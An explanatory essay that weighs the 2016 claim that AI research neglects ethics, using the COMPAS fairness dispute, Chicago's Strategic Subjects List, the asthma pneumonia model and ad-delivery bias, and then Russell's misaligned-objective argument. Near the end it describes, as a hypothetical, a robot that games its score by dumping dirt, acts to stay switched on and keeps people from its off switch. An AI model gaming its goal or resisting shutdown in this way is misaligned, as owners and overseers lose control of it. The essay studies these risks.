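# Whether AI Research Neglects Ethics and Social Impact: The Mid-2010s Claim and the Evidence Since

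## What was claimed, and what AI research was like in the mid-2010s

The blind-spot claim is that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), as a community, neglect the ethical and social consequences of their work. Its best-known statement is a three-page comment in the journal *Nature*, Crawford and Calo's *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016). Kate Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and Ryan Calo a law professor at the University of Washington. They argued that AI systems were already in use in hospitals and courtrooms, but that there was no agreed way to assess their effects on people. Other writers in the same years accused the field of heading towards very capable machines without working out how to control them. Many AI researchers rejected both charges, saying the work was under way.

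The AI in question was mostly machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written.

### From ImageNet to the *Nature* article

In 2012 a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a stack of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between them, example by example, until the outputs are right. The idea was decades old, but such networks had been too slow for large problems. AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics processors, chips meant for video games, and the result surprised the field. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) quotes the contest's organiser, who called it an "unexpected outcome", and one of the winners, who recalled how quickly the acquisition offers came in. Deep learning, the use of neural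 networks with many layers, became the leading method in AI within a few years.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose intelligence, for a reported £400 million. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how people might lose control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, read it and likened AI research to summoning a demon. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers, released an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial.

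The US government got involved the following year. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, announced four public workshops, and Fortune (2016) listed Crawford among the scheduled speakers. The law blog Inside Privacy listed the workshops' topics as legal and governance questions (Seattle, 24 May), AI for social good (Washington, 7 June), "safety and control" (Pittsburgh, 28 June), and social and economic implications "in the near-term" (New York, 7 July). According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the New York event, 100 experts spent a day there discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare in private before an evening session open to the public. The White House (2016) received 161 responses to a separate call for written comments.

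The National Science and Technology Council published the government's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 October 2016. The *Nature* article came out a day later, according to Crawford's list of publications, and appeared in print on 20 October. Its authors were part of the official discussion, since they had helped to organise the workshops.

### The researchers, their conferences and peer review

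The prestigious place to publish in computer science is generally a conference, as Boaz Barak wrote in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM. In physics or medicine, it is a journal. Vrettas and Sanderson, in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, compared citations to more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers, and concluded that no other field values conferences so highly. The table below lists AI's five flagship conferences, with counts from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* by Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026).

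| Conference | Full name | Papers 2014 | Papers 2016 | Papers 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) | Neural Information Processing Systems | 411 | 569 | 4,035 |
| ICML | International Conference on Machine Learning | 310 | 322 | 2,610 |
| ICLR | International Conference on Learning Representations | 38 | 80 | 2,260 |
| AAAI | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 447 | 676 | 2,331 |
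| IJCAI | International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence | no meeting | 647 | 790 |
| All five | | 1,206 | 2,294 | 12,026 |

By this measure, the field that Crawford and Calo criticised was about a fifth the size of today's. It was already growing fast, and attendance at six of the largest conferences rose 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*.

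Most of these researchers worked at universities. Coakley and colleagues used an older sample of 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016, in which 69 papers had an author from a company. Direct company funding was rarer. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that it supported 4% of papers at the top AI conferences in 2016 and 11% by 2020. But universities and companies were becoming less separate. Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that before 2012 companies had about the same presence at AI conferences as at other computing conferences, and that their share at AI conferences rose only after the ImageNet result. They estimated that the largest technology firms then published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they would have without that result.

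Companies also hired AI researchers, and a professor who wrote papers on image recognition in 2012 could well be working by 2016 for a firm that sold it. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and their rivals spent some $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, according to The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016). In the same year Uber "cleaned out" the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, in the words of Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), and by 2018 more than half of new AI PhDs were going into industry.

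For anyone on this path, career progress depended heavily on acceptance at flagship conferences. Ahmed and Wahed note that universities give conference papers considerable weight when deciding on tenure, meaning a permanent post. Cortes and Lawrence add that companies used "top-tier" papers in performance reviews (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They had chaired the selection of papers for NIPS 2014, which 2,581 people attended. Authors submitted 1,678 papers by a fixed deadline. Volunteer reviewers, mostly researchers with their own papers to write, scored them, and the organisers accepted 414, about one in four. The reviewers' instructions named four criteria: quality, clarity, originality and significance. Ethics was not one of them. A reviewer might have counted social importance as part of "significance", but authors could leave out what a method might do to people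 without breaking a rule or losing marks.

Cortes and Lawrence also tested the review process by giving 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. A second run of the reviewing would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Subjective opinion accounted for half of the variation in reviewers' scores, and among accepted papers the scores had no relation to later citations. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale at NeurIPS 2021, and the committees disagreed on 23% of papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Barak's viewpoint describes the 2014 figures as unsurprising because any refereeing is partly subjective. With this much disagreement, one accepted or rejected paper is poor evidence of what the field valued, and claims about the field need to draw on many papers.

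### From the laboratory into institutions

To build a credit score with machine learning, a lender starts with records of what it knew about past borrowers and whether they repaid their loans. A program searches for the combination of facts that best separates those who repaid from those who did not, then uses it to score new applicants. The same procedure can produce a medical risk score from records of patients and their complications, or a score for a judge from records of defendants and later arrests, so the techniques spread easily from one field to another. They could also reproduce old unfairness, because the program learns from what past lenders, doctors and police officers did and recorded.

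By 2016 such systems were in ordinary use. Crawford and Calo wrote that physicians used them to guide diagnoses, law firms to estimate a client's chance of winning, financial institutions to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to hire, and judges to gauge the risk of reoffending. A White House report on big data and civil rights had covered some of these uses that May. Its case studies, as quoted in the mathbabe blog post *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), were on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. Nextgov's *If Unchecked, Big Data Could Lead to Discrimination* (2016) describes how a lender could use phone bills, schooling and social media connections to score a person with no credit history. This might help the person get a first loan, but the new data might also widen existing gaps between groups.

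The people who built these products were often not the people who published at NIPS. For instance, a private company sold the courtroom scores and kept their workings secret. A university researcher who improved a general learning method might never find out which bank or police force had adopted it. Anyone who criticizes "AI researchers" therefore has to explain how they are connected to deployed systems, those already in use on people. Crawford and Calo's explanation was that such systems had spread "in part thanks to the enthusiasm of AI researchers".

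### Present harms and future risks

Present harms come from deployed systems, such as an unfairly refused loan, a loss of privacy or a police patrol sent to the wrong neighbourhood. Future risks are dangers from AI much more capable than today's, including loss of human control and human extinction. The White House programme roughly followed this division, covering control in Pittsburgh and "near-term" effects in New York.

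The line between present harms and future risks is blurry. Fortune's report on the workshops named displaced workers and autonomous weapons as the worries. Neither requires a machine smarter than people, but in 2016 both were still largely in the future. Some research also addresses both concerns. A technique that shows why a program reached its answer is useful to a rejected borrower now and would help engineers check a far more capable system later. Still, the two concerns had different advocates and relied on different evidence. Present harms leave records that people can examine, while the case for future risks has to rest on argument and experiments with weaker systems. People who require records of harm will therefore find that case weak.

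### Four claims under one name

The claim that AI research has a blind spot can mean any of four things, and the *Nature* article includes wording that fits each.

The plainest version of the claim is that researchers do not study the social effects of AI. Crawford and Calo wrote of "a major blind spot in thinking about AI". The obvious test is to count papers, but the result depends a good deal on which venues are counted. On the totals above, 1% of the flagship papers of 2016 would be about 23 papers. Some of the work that Crawford and Calo cited had appeared in a law review, and they pointed to a small workshop on fairness in machine learning as a promising sign. A tally of main-programme conference papers misses both. It can also overcount, by including papers that mention fairness in the last paragraph but do not study social effects.

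The claim about method was that there were "no agreed methods" for assessing the lasting effects of these systems on populations. A hundred studies that each used a different measure would refute the claim about attention, but not this one. Evidence against it would be two teams separately examining the same system, choosing the same procedure and getting compatible results, or a hospital being able to demand a named assessment of a diagnostic program as it can demand trial results for a drug. Crawford and Calo asked about "sustained effects", which are harder to assess. Following what a courtroom score does to a district over ten years is a much bigger job than measuring the score's error rate once.

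Neglect can also be a matter of conduct, since people can know that a system may do harm and release it anyway. Crawford and Calo said that even researchers who dismissed talk of superhuman machines supported bringing "relatively untested" systems into social institutions. Surveys of opinion are weak evidence of conduct, because a worried researcher may change nothing. Better evidence is whether a team tested its system on the kind of people it would affect, whether anyone dropped a project after an objection, and whether conferences changed their rules and authors then changed their research. The standard should also vary with the job, because an engineer at a company has more say over a product than a doctoral student who publishes a theorem.

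Critics can make those three complaints about the field's handling of future risks as easily as about its handling of present harms. The diversion claim, by contrast, is only that fear of future AI causes the neglect of present harms. The phrase "distracting researchers" comes from the summary line above the *Nature* article, which refers to the two authors in the third person. In the body, they write that hypothetical situations had dominated "the public debate", a milder claim about a different group of people.

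Diversion is also the hardest of the four to establish, because it is a claim about cause. It requires evidence that the neglect exists and that there would have been less of it without the fear. Showing that both kinds of concern rose or fell together would not be enough, since a growing field may produce more of everything. Stronger evidence would be a survey in which the people most worried about extinction cared least about biased courtroom scores, an experiment in which reading about one danger lowered concern for the other, or records of grant money moving between them. Public alarm about superintelligence took off in 2014, so if AI papers covered social effects just as little in 2010, the alarm cannot have started the neglect.

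## The case that researchers overlooked systems already in use

Crawford and Calo described a lack of "agreed methods" for assessing deployed systems, a gap that was likely to matter more as those systems spread. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, saw a $2 trillion opportunity in AI over the coming decade. In some settings, the harms of AI already fell hardest on disadvantaged groups. Crawford and Calo argued that the usual ways of handling ethical concerns could not close the gap. Researchers from many disciplines needed to develop a new approach, and governments, foundations and companies needed to fund it.

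The article argues against adopting decision-making software without finding out whether it decides better or worse than people do. It does not claim that software decides worse, and it allows that software might help to reduce human prejudice, as engineers hoped.

Crawford had put part of the case more sharply in June 2016, in a New York Times essay titled "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She wrote that alarm about superintelligent machines was a distraction from the discrimination that software was already producing. Her examples included Nikon cameras that misread Asian faces as blinking and an Amazon same-day delivery service that skipped some mostly black neighbourhoods. Unlike the *Nature* article, her essay also offered an explanation for the focus on superintelligence. She argued that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men, who had little to fear from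 biased software, and that AI would reflect the values of whoever built it.

### Three existing responses

Crawford and Calo called the most common response "deploy and comply". A company releases a product, follows the law and usual industry practice, and fixes whatever draws complaints. Google adjusted its image-recognition program in 2015 after the program labelled a black couple as gorillas. Facebook removed pictures of nude children, but after the public objected, it made an exception for the famous photograph of Kim Phúc fleeing a napalm attack. In September 2016 several large companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, formed the Partnership on AI to develop shared standards.

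The weakness is that somebody has to notice the harm first. People could see the gorilla label on their own screens, but someone refused a bank loan cannot see which applications the bank approved, so they can complain only about the refusal. Meanwhile, companies were "relatively free to field test their AI systems on the public". The new partnership would help only if it made room for independent critics.

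"Values in design" starts earlier, before a product exists. Scholars such as Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had developed ways of asking whom a product will affect and what those people care about. A team might, for example, run focus groups on privacy and use the answers to design a phone app or a driverless car. The article recommends that AI developers do more of this. But the exercise usually assumes that the product will go ahead. A focus group can help a team decide how to show a judge a risk score, and it is much less likely to conclude that the court should have no score or that the prototype is too unreliable to use outside the laboratory.

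The last response was the thought experiment. The most popular examples were the machine that escapes human control and the trolley problem, which dates from 1967. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five men, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will hit one. Commentators had turned this into a puzzle about whom a driverless car should hit. Crawford and Calo thought the puzzle too narrow to guide policy. A city deciding about driverless cars has to ask whether the money would do more good in public transport, how safe a car must be before it goes on the road, who will measure its safety, and how the cars will affect traffic and drivers' jobs.

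The article describes all three responses as valuable but insufficient, even together. That seems fair, but the list is odd for an article about a blind spot in research, because it covers what companies do, what design scholars recommend and what the public argues about. Technical work by AI researchers on fairness gets only the line about a workshop near the end. The "deploy and comply" section does include one piece of research, a "red button" for halting a system that is getting out of control. The article cites a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau in the proceedings of an AI conference, so the button is a strange example of a company doing the minimum to avoid scrutiny.

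### Social-systems analysis, and what happened in Chicago

Their own proposal is social-systems analysis, which would examine an AI system's possible effects on everyone affected, at every stage from conception through design and deployment to regulation. The work would need philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Researchers might ask how AiCure, an app that checks whether patients take their pills and reports to their doctors, changes the relationship between doctor and patient. They might also ask why wealthy investors can demand an explanation of decisions about their money when poor loan applicants cannot. The proposal's first step is for researchers to study how differences in wealth, information and basic services shape the data AI systems learn from.

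The longest example in the article is a police programme in Chicago, which Crawford and Calo described as "heat maps" for identifying people likely to be involved in a shooting. The programme was actually a list of names, officially called the Strategic Subjects List. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) explains that its nickname was the "heat list".

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version. Engineers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had used the police department's arrest records to count, for each person, how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims and how many homicide victims were one arrest further removed. From those counts they estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. Police staff reviewed the scores, and in March 2013 the department put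 426 people on the list and left district commanders to decide what to do about them.

The department would not assign people to the list at random, which would have been the cleanest test. But some people with high scores were left off the list, partly because each district had its own quota and partly because staff used discretion. Saunders and colleagues used them to build a comparison group similar to the people on the list in age, arrest history and risk score. After a year, the people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to have been victims of a shooting or a homicide. Citywide homicides had been falling before the list existed and kept falling at about the same pace. Three of the year's 405 homicide victims had been on the list.

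The list did affect policing. Officers were about 50% more likely to record a contact with someone on it, and the estimated chance of an arrest for a shooting was 2.88 times as high. The arrest estimate is unreliable because it rests on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. Police explained that when a shooting happened, they looked through the list for suspects, although the model estimated who might become a victim.

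This example strongly supports Crawford and Calo's argument. An engineer could have checked the model's predictions against the homicide records for years without discovering how officers were using them. The evaluators found out by conducting 43 interviews and observing management meetings, where more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Commanders had received almost no guidance. But the evaluators worked at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and published in a criminology journal. The *Nature* article names criminology as one of the "silos" that give only a partial view, yet this criminology study did find out how officers were using the predictions.

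The evaluation also leaves open whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Fortune reported that John Hollywood, one of its authors, mostly blamed the execution. By the developers' count, 29% of the top 400 people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. A social-systems analysis would start earlier, by examining what shaped the arrest records. It would compare them with what residents and oversight committees said about policing in those neighbourhoods, and check whether the police used similar techniques to predict misconduct by their own officers. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used statistics to flag potentially problematic officers, so such techniques existed.

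### The asthma patients

The article's medical example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 data-mining conference paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. In Crawford and Calo's version, a machine-learning technique predicted complications in pneumonia patients well but "instructed doctors" to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

In the mid-1990s, a project tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The hospitals never used the models to make those decisions. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records they scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler and older method. A third method produced readable rules, including one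 that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so good that fewer of them died. A program that used the rule to decide who needed a hospital bed would have denied them the treatment that had kept them alive. The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody could read, for instance about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression for use on patients and accepted the lower accuracy.

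Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients, using a method that graphs each factor's contribution to the risk separately. Doctors can inspect a graph and redraw or delete it if it makes no medical sense. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two suspicious patterns that made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the others they tried on the same data.

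The records in the asthma case were accurate, and collecting more of them from the same hospitals would have reinforced the program's mistake. Recognizing the problem required knowing how the hospitals treated asthma. Crawford and Calo wanted analysts to look for this kind of knowledge, and for the influence of insurance policies on who gets which treatment. Boing Boing's summary of the *Nature* article, *AI's blind spot*, omitted the need for such knowledge when it reduced the argument to "garbage in, garbage out".

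The example is evidence against neglect, though, because machine-learning researchers found the flaw, held back their most accurate system because of it, and then wrote a paper about how to catch such flaws. Caruana presented the case again at NIPS in 2016, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*.

### Names and arrest records

To support the claim that AI's harms fall unequally, Crawford and Calo cited two studies of race. The older one, Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), began with a Google search for her name, which brought up an ad suggesting that Sweeney, a Harvard professor, had an arrest record. Instant Checkmate, the company behind the ad, sold public records and had no arrest on file for her.

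Sweeney took first names that earlier research had linked to black or white babies and found 2,184 real people with those names. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried advertisements supplied by Google. On Reuters.com, 60% of Instant Checkmate's advertisements for black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% for white-identifying names. The "25% more likely" in the *Nature* article comes from this comparison, though the article attributes it to Google searches.

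On Google's own site, 92% of the advertiser's ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80% for white-identifying names, a smaller relative difference. But these percentages count only searches that brought up one of those ads, which searches for white-identifying names rarely did. The 835 black-identifying names brought up 335 ads suggestive of arrest, or about 40 per hundred names, while the 1,349 white-identifying names brought up 53, or about 4 per hundred. If anything, the figure Crawford and Calo chose understates the disparity on Google.com.

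Sweeney did not establish the cause. Advertisers could give Google several versions of a text, and Google's system learned to show the version that attracted the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied harsher wording for black-identifying names, although its founders said they had given Google the same text for groups of surnames. Alternatively, the company might have supplied the same wording for all names, and users might have clicked more often on "arrest" when it appeared beside a black-identifying name. In that case, the system would have reproduced its users' prejudice without anyone at either company intending it. The two explanations require different remedies.

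### The COMPAS dispute

The other study was about COMPAS, a score that Northpointe (now Equivant) sold to courts to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that the software was biased against black people.

ProPublica described its method in a companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic offences and some other minor offences. The final sample had 7,214 defendants. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or higher as a warning, or flag. The table gives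 the results for the black and white defendants in the sample, calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those flagged, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those arrested again, share flagged | 72% | 52% |
| Of those not arrested again, share flagged | 45% | 23% |

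ProPublica based its charge of bias on the bottom row. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, black defendants were three times as likely to have been flagged.

Northpointe ran its own analysis of the data. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion and appeals to two other standards, "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity". Accuracy equity means that the score ranks people by risk equally well within each race. Predictive parity means that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. COMPAS came close to meeting both standards on the reporters' own figures. It ranked pairs of defendants of the same race correctly about 62% of the time for either race, and 63% of flagged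 black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again.

Both sides calculated correctly but disagreed about which statistical measure defined fairness. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot make all the measures equal between the groups.

The reason takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people flagged wrongly, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

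False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) appeared in the same month as the *Nature* article and used this relation to analyse COMPAS. Suppose a score has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of group A reoffend and 30% of group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
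| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged (60% of them reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more flags in total, so it has more wrong ones, and these are spread over fewer people who don't reoffend.

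A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but then either the score would identify fewer reoffenders or a flag would mean a different chance of reoffending in different groups. If group A's rate fell to 17% and a flag still meant a 60% chance of reoffending, the score could identify only about 129 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) makes the general point that, outside trivial cases, no score can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

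Roughly three-quarters of the Broward County gap in false positive rates would remain even if COMPAS had the same PPV and TPR for both races. If both were set to the values COMPAS achieved over all defendants, 61% and 63%, and each race kept its actual rate of rearrest, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the rest of the gap arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who went on to a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones (fourth row of the first table).

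According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data were also flawed because the reporters applied their two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive rates. It should not change the three-quarters estimate much either, because the extra reoffenders raise both p and PPV, and the two effects roughly cancel.

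A deeper problem is that p counts arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher p for the same behaviour. The formula takes p as given, but the kind of inquiry that Crawford and Calo proposed could examine what produces it.

### What was missing from the "agreed methods"

Methods for testing a score for racial bias already existed in 2016. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* notes that psychometrics, the study of mental and educational testing, had widely accepted standards for this, and that researchers had recently applied them to COMPAS. The reporters took their method from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, written by a researcher at the Salvation Army. That study found that a different risk score had wrongly rated 42.7% of the African American men and 27.7% of the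 white men as high risk.

At least two established methods existed for evaluating the product, but they gave opposite results. The phrase "no agreed methods" is therefore accurate only in the sense that there was no agreement on which to use. More data could not have settled that, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter most and to whom. A judge reading a score needs to know how often a flag is right, while a defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the chance of being flagged anyway.

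Risk assessments had also rarely been tested for validity or racial bias. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 of them in 2013 and found that most had been validated in only one or two American studies, often by the people who had developed them. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of American research on whether the scores were racially biased. Eric Holder, while Attorney General, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study possible bias in the scores, but the commission told ProPublica that it was not doing so.

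The complaint was also about "sustained" effects, whereas the COMPAS dispute was about the accuracy of predictions. Neither side measured the score's effects, such as whether judges followed it, how many extra days people spent in jail, or whether they lost jobs while there. Sweeney recorded which advertisements appeared but didn't test whether any employer saw one and turned somebody down. The asthma rule was never used on patients. Only Saunders and colleagues compared people subject to a system with similar people who were not, and they followed them for a year. The complaint looks right about lasting effects, and the article's own references support it.

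Social-systems analysis was also not yet an agreed method. An analyst instructed to think through "all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties" would still not know where to stop, how to weigh a shorter hospital stay against a missed diagnosis, or what result should keep a product off the market. Two teams could follow the instruction conscientiously and reach different answers. The approach is better understood as a research programme, and much of its value lies in the questions it adds.

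The 2016 AI Now report, which came out of that July's New York symposium and is cited in the *Nature* article, made more concrete recommendations. It called for research on how to measure the accuracy and fairness of AI systems during design and use, and on how to notify people of errors and correct them. It also called for sound methods of assessing social and economic effects in real settings, which government agencies could use in investigations and enforcement. It recommended that developers work with the communities their systems affect, that the field become more diverse, and that professional bodies update their codes of ethics and the related training.

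The report also recommended confirming that two American laws, on computer misuse and on copy protection, do not restrict research into AI accountability. An outsider who wants to test a commercial system may have to use it in ways its owner forbids. Sweeney thanked Harvard's lawyers in her acknowledgements for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats". Legal risk may explain why some of the research was missing, rather than nobody having thought of it.

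### From harm to neglect

Almost all of this evidence is about harm or the risk of it. It makes a good case that deployed systems needed more scrutiny than they were getting. But the blind-spot claim is about what AI researchers focus on, and judging it requires looking at who built these systems and who examined them.

Most of the people who built these systems were outside the research community. University engineers did develop Chicago's list, but version 1.0 was a formula with two inputs, much simpler than the neural networks that dominated the flagship conferences. Google's advertising system is the clearest case of machine learning being used on the public, but even there the advertiser or the people clicking on the ads may have been at fault. The article argues that researchers' enthusiasm helped such systems spread, but it gives no example of a researcher promoting one. It also gives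 no source for the statement that many researchers supported putting "relatively untested" AI into social institutions.

Machine-learning researchers themselves uncovered the asthma rule. Sweeney's paper combines computer science with sociology and mentions that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues were already working on algorithms to ensure racial fairness. These cases show that some people in the field were looking for such problems, but they give little indication of how many, and the rest of the field may still have neglected them.

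COMPAS is the best example in support of the blind-spot claim. Courts across the United States were using such risk scores, and checking them required only simple arithmetic, yet the issue gained wide attention only after a team of journalists obtained data through a public records request. Criminologists had traditionally studied risk scores, which partly excuses AI researchers for overlooking them. Once the data were public, researchers quickly began using them, and *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* credits the investigation with helping to propel interest in algorithmic fairness. This response suggests that researchers had not been looking at the problem but were willing to study it when given the data.

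The charge of distraction has the least evidence behind it. An editor may have written the summary line that makes it, but Crawford had already called the alarm a distraction in her June essay. Neither piece names a researcher who dropped work on bias to worry about superintelligence, or a grant that went to one subject instead of the other. For its milder remark about the public debate, the *Nature* article cites Nick Bostrom's book and a chapter on the ethics of driverless cars. These are examples of the debate and don't measure how prominent it was or whose attention it diverted.

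## The case that researchers overlooked the control of future systems

Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to look at systems already in use, while a rival group of critics worried about machines not yet built. These critics said AI researchers were trying to match or exceed human intelligence and had hardly asked what would happen if they succeeded. The best known of them, Stuart Russell, was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig.

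According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Russell describes the ultimate goal of AI research as a general-purpose method that works on every type of problem. Such a method has no purpose of its own, so somebody has to supply one. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual approach the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a system a fixed, known objective to optimize. Researchers had become increasingly good at optimization, but Russell expected the objective to cause trouble because people find it hard to specify what they want completely and correctly.

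The worry about controlling future systems was much older than deep learning. The mathematician Norbert Wiener watched a checkers program learn to beat its creator, and in 1960 he warned people to make sure the goal they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire". The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the warning.

### A vacuum cleaner with the wrong goal

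*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) borrows an example from a textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner's goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

The danger of a wrong goal grows with the machine's abilities. Suppose a robot vacuum scores one point for each gram of dirt it collects, and the floor has 100 grams on it. A basic robot that can only drive around and suck gets its highest possible score, 100, by cleaning the floor. The goal is already wrong, but no test of this robot would reveal it. A better robot can open its container. If it needs ten minutes to tip out the dirt and collect it again, it can score 600 in an hour, and the owner may well come home to a dirty floor. A far more capable robot could find the soil in the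 flowerpots. It could also predict that its score will stop rising when somebody switches it off, so the highest-scoring plans would be those in which nobody reaches the switch.

All three models have the same goal, but the more capable ones have more ways of raising their score, and many of the new ways are bad for the owner. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

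Russell and colleagues note that the goal should have been a clean floor. That goal would stop the machine from dumping dirt, but a capable enough machine might then throw out the plants, which drop leaves, or lock the children out of the room. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes the general problem. Suppose *n* variables describe a situation and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. The result may be terrible if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

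Russell's second step, in the passage that AI Impacts quotes, was that any sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". The third vacuum cleaner, for example, would tend to keep itself running because it collects more dirt if it stays on.

Neither step holds for every machine. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) turned the first into a mathematical model, in which a person gives a machine an incomplete version of their values to optimize. The damage is unlimited only under certain conditions, which the paper derives exactly. The model also gives two remedies that work in theory if engineers implement them correctly: the machine limits its impact on the world, or people keep interacting with it as it works. On the second step, Russell and colleagues asked for research on when acquiring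 resources is the best strategy. They suggested studying goals of limited scope and systems that give little weight to the distant future. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal covers only the next ten minutes gains little by stockpiling batteries.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes abandoning the fixed objective and building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a vacuum cleaner could treat someone reaching for its off switch as evidence that it had the wrong objective.

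The first step of the argument doesn't depend on superhuman machines. Quanta Magazine (2020) gave YouTube's recommendation system as an example. The company wanted to maximize viewing time, and computer scientists and users began to notice that the system seemed to do this by recommending increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos. Those observations don't show how much the system changed what people watched. But the suspected fault, pursuing a stated goal in a way the designers didn't intend, is the same as in the vacuum cleaner example, and it concerns a product that billions of people use.

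### The open letter of January 2015

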